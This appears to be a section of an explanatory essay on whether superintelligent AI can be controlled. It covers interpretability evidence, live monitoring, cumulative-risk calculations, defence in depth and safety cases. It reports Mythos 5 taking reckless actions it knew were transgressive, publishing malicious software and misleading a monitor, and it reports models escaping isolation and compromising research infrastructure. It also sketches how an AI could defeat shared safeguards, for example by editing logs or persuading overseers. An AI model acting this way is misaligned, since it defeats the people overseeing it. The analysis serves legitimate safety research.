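A model's internal activity could provide evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas, such as the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. In tests before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. Without such signs, the same actions might look like innocent mistakes.

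The evidence from the malicious-software incident was less clear. Anthropic says that its analyses "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements contradicted its internal state or were more confident than it was. Investigators can reasonably use such analyses to decide where to look next, but they would not be enough to approve a powerful system. Researchers might find no suspicious pattern only because they did not know which pattern to look for.

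In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Their result concerns deliberate sabotage and does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour.

### Watching the system in use

Monitoring has a great advantage over testing because it covers the situations that actually arise. It can also stop an action as it happens. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. The anti-hacking filters on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, and a separate filter for dangerous actions by coding agents would have blocked two of them.

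Three incidents are a small sample. A filter that caught only 37% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all three, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. Anthropic also ran these checks after it knew what had happened, so they are better evidence of how its monitors handle past failures than of how they will handle new ones.

Rare failures are hard to find even in complete records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and one of these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The full search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have read 9.2 million transcripts,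 so confidence in this result depends on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another.

Monitoring can also have gaps in coverage. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported several such gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to watch its internal agents.

Even complete coverage helps only if overseers can act on an alarm in time. AISI's alarm came three days after the behaviour began, but its staff could still shut down every run, and GitHub helped them remove what the agents had left behind. With a superintelligence, a three-day delay might leave overseers unable to do the same.

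## How much certainty does safety require, and can partial safeguards supply it?

Tests and monitors leave some chance of failure, and so do proofs, because their assumptions may be wrong. Whether this makes a superintelligence uncontrollable depends on how much risk people can accept. Yampolskiy accepts no risk where human survival is at stake. Without that premise, control could be adequate even without a perfect guarantee.

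### The case for a perfect guarantee

The best reason for such a strict standard is that nobody could correct an existential failure, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. Flying, by contrast, became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed the cause.

The system would also have to stay safe for as long as it existed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. In its paraphrase, Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine and says it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system kept learning, changed its own code and dealt with malicious people.

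One safe system would not be enough either. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that someone could copy an AI that others had proved safe, remove its safety features and distribute the result. Someone else might independently develop an equally capable AI without safety features.

Yampolskiy concludes that for existential effects "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is true of the outcome, since humanity either survives or doesn't. But the probability of survival comes in degrees, and a 0.001% chance of extinction is far better than a 10% chance. Similarly, jumpers have good reason to want a parachute that fails less often, even though any parachute either opens or doesn't.

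The stakes justify a very strict safety standard. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. But engineers might still be able to meet such a standard.

### How small risks accumulate

Suppose a superintelligence has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster. If that risk never changes, the chance of a disaster within a century is

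1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

At a constant yearly risk of 0.1%, the cumulative risk reaches about 63% within a thousand years and keeps approaching 100%. To limit the cumulative risk to 1% over a century, people would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.01%.

The result is very different if the risk changes from year to year. Let p₁ be the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second year if there was no disaster in the first, and so on. The chance of getting through n years without a disaster is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the chance of a disaster in that time is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. Every case in the table starts with a first-year risk of 0.1%.

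| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of disaster within 100 years | Chance of disaster ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.5% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Halves each year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Is 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 0.5% | 100% |
| Doubles every ten years | Over 99.99% | 100% |

In the fourth row, the risk is half as large in the second year as in the first, a third as large in the third year, and so on. The risk falls too slowly to prevent a disaster forever, but the chance of one is only about 1.4% after a million years.

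Permanent safety therefore doesn't require the risk to be zero in any year. The comparison with perpetual motion fails because conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine, however well built, while no known law stops the yearly risk from falling. The undecidability theorems don't show that an AI cannot keep a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" through many rounds of self-modification, which Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, said a proof of impossibility would have to show.

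It is much less certain that the risk would really fall. It might fall if people kept finding and fixing faults, or if a well-behaved AI helped them check its successors. It might rise if systems became more capable or more numerous faster than safeguards improved. The total risk also can't be lower than the risk over the first years. If the risk in the first year is 20%, the total is at least 20%, even if every later year is perfectly safe.

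### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's paradox about the order "Disobey!" relies on a standard of perfect obedience rather than safety, under which an AI is fully under control only if it can satisfy every order, even a contradictory one.

But failing such an order is not a loss of control, because no action would satisfy the order. A thermostat cannot keep a room at exactly 15°C and exactly 20°C at once, but its owner can still choose either temperature or turn it off. An AI could reply that the order contradicts itself and wait for another. If it still stops when told to, its overseers have lost no control. They would have a problem if it treated the contradiction as an excuse to ignore later orders.

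Conflicts between orders that make sense separately cause more trouble. If one overseer tells a system to stop and another tells it to continue, it can't obey both. Designers can settle many such cases in advance, for example by giving priority to any order to stop.

Yampolskiy makes a better point about who gives the orders. A perfectly obedient AI could still do terrible harm if someone gave it malicious orders, and if any user can control it, its developers are not in control. That is a good reason to restrict who has authority over a powerful system, but it has nothing to do with the paradox.

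### No technology meets the standard

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the demand for perfect safety. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. In his view, the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

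A demand for zero risk would also rule out air traffic control, hospital software and every government with nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy partly accepts this, since he argues that keeping humans in charge is unsafe too. But if neither people nor machines can meet a standard, it can't help us choose between them.

Not building a superintelligence also has risks. People might die of diseases it could have cured, and a less careful developer might build one instead. Amodei worries most that authoritarian states would build one first. Leicht writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that halting AI progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder.

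These are good objections to a standard of zero risk, but they don't show that the actual risk is low enough. Engineers made other technologies safe largely by learning from failures, which works only if people survive the failures. Koçak and colleagues found that Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, disagree mainly about whether people could recover from AI's failures and how quickly AI will become more capable. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology.

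LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures appearing along the way. For example, everyone might have an AI assistant that blocks persuasive messages from hostile AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. If he is right, early failures would be survivable and the yearly risk might well fall. But the assistant would have to be trustworthy and about as capable as the attacker, so this defence would work only if people had already solved much of the alignment problem.

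Amodei's critics also doubt that the risk can be made "very small" soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the larger claim without arguing for it and that even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate". Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concludes that reducing the risk that far would probably take an international agreement.

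### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally make sure a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the failure to solve the problem so far is only weak evidence that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, and that early failures are little indication of which.

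A small calculation shows when this is right. Suppose someone initially thinks that control is as likely to be possible as impossible. If it is possible, researchers had a 20% chance of finding a solution by now. Their failure then raises the probability of impossibility from 50% to only

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%

If researchers had a 90% chance of finding a solution if one existed, their failure would raise the probability that none exists from 50% to 91%. Failure is weak evidence of impossibility if researchers have made little effort, or if the systems they need to study don't exist yet. Christiano wrote this no later than 2020, and by the ten-year yardstick continued failure should count for more now than it did then.

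The optimists have no proof either. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, put the chance of successful alignment at about 90%. After allowing for the views of other thoughtful people, he lowered it to about 80%, which still leaves about a 20% chance of failure.

People who say that control is impossible need to prove it. But even if nobody can, people who want to run a dangerous system still need good evidence that it is safe. Similarly, a drug company can't sell a new pill merely because its critics have failed to prove that safe pills cannot exist.

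KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, gives a reason to place this second burden firmly on developers. Grace argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. Grace likens people who worry that AI development might never restart to someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. The comparison is persuasive if everyone stops, but less so if one careful developer stops and the others continue.

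### Three safeguards that each stop 90%

People who accept some risk usually rely on several safeguards at once, which engineers call defence in depth. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each stop 90% of failures. If the safeguards fail independently, the share of failures that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same failures, 10% get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

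Even a small overlap in weaknesses can make combined safeguards much less effective. Suppose each of the three safeguards still stops 90% of failures overall, but in 1% of cases a shared weakness defeats them all, perhaps because they all rely on a log that the AI can edit. If they are independent in the other cases, about 1.1% of failures get through, nearly eleven times as many as if they were fully independent. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 1.0%, but fixing the log would bring it below 0.1%.

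Unlike an accident, a capable adversary looks for weaknesses that safeguards share. It can search for an action that passes every check, tamper with a computer that several safeguards depend on, or persuade a person who has authority over all of them. It may also get many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is about 63%. A safeguard that also alerts people can therefore be much more useful than one that only blocks, because people can shut the system down after its first blocked attempt and prevent the rest.

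Safeguards can also fail together without any such plan. For example, while publishing malicious software, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, and this claim later misled one of Anthropic's monitors. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. Any safeguards that ran on the compromised parts could have failed at the same time.

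Engineers can design safeguards to allow for failures, including their own. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company built its central system for halting models to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if it fails itself. But someone or something must decide to use it, so it may help little if the monitors miss the problem.

The number of safeguards on a list can be misleading too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses the phrase "defense in depth" for a plan that covers a model's whole life. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse at release. These measures apply largely at different stages, so a model that escapes during research may have had to get past only the isolation.

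### Stopping, or building only what people can verify

The three main practical conclusions people draw from these arguments are that we should not build a superintelligence, that we should build only what we can verify, or that we should proceed on the best available evidence.

Nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligent AI safely, and that is reason enough not to build one, even without proof that doing so safely is impossible. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

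If control were impossible, people would need a permanent ban, and small risks accumulate for bans too. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone successfully defies the ban, it has about a 9.5% chance of failing within a century. However, a proof of impossibility might make the ban easier to enforce. Christiano points out that nobody wants to build an unaligned AI, so such a proof would help people agree not to build one.

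A company deciding whether to stop alone has a harder choice. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley imagines a developer with an 80% chance of a good outcome whose rivals have only a 60% chance, and concludes that stopping alone is a bad bet. That depends on how likely the rivals are to go ahead. If the probability that one of them does is q, and the outcome is good when none does, stopping gives a good outcome with probability 1 − 0.4q, which is better than 80% whenever q is below one half. It might be that low if other companies would also stop, or if governments could make them.

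Tegmark and Omohundro propose building only what people can verify, and Aguirre also leaves room for this approach. It suits systems with narrow, exact specifications. Today's proofs can cover where an AI sends data but not how its advice affects the reader, so anyone who followed this rule strictly would have to give up general-purpose AI systems that talk freely to people, which would be a large loss. Like a ban, the rule protects people only if nearly every developer follows it.

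### Safety cases

Leading AI companies have chosen to proceed, and some want to justify each step with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Both definitions allow some risk, so someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

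A safety case for a coding assistant might start from the claim that the assistant will not do serious damage to a company's computers. The case could support this by arguing that the assistant cannot reach the most important machines, and that a monitor would stop harmful commands on the others. It would then give evidence for each point, such as testers' attempts to get past these safeguards, and list what would make the argument fail. A critic could attack a particular step, which is much harder to do with a general assurance that the assistant is safe.

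OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI added safety cases to its risk management, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

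In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under strong pressure to continue, auditors might approve weak arguments, and companies would carry on as dangerously as before, now with the auditors' approval. Westover also compares waiting for a safety case to fail to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A dangerous model could also be stolen even if the company never deploys it.

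The cliff objection applies less to OpenAI's September proposal, which covers training as well as deployment. The first objection is much harder to answer. Testing leaves gaps in the evidence, especially for a system that recognises when it is being tested. Safety cases show where these gaps are without filling them. Westover doesn't conclude that the gaps are permanent, and wants companies to slow down now while researchers develop a better science of risk assessment.

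Even a perfect assessment would not be enough, because correctly finding that a model is too dangerous protects people only if the developer then stops. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development also requires progress in making systems safe and the ability to hold back their capabilities when necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

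### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic gave an example of such restraint on November 30, 2026. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei announces that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic had decided that its alignment and security, including its protection against theft of the model, were not yet good enough for the next generation, and it wanted to improve them. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

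Lifland's forecast is that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Larger measures would do more:

- Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.
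- Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay it by about two months.
- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think even this would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more lasting policy.

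These forecasts measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but a delay can have other benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to close a security gap through which someone would have stolen the model, the benefit could be far greater than two or three days suggests. The effect on alignment is harder to know, because nobody can yet measure how well a model's good behaviour will hold up when it is far more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed. Since the delay is voluntary, the company itself would decide whether more time is needed.
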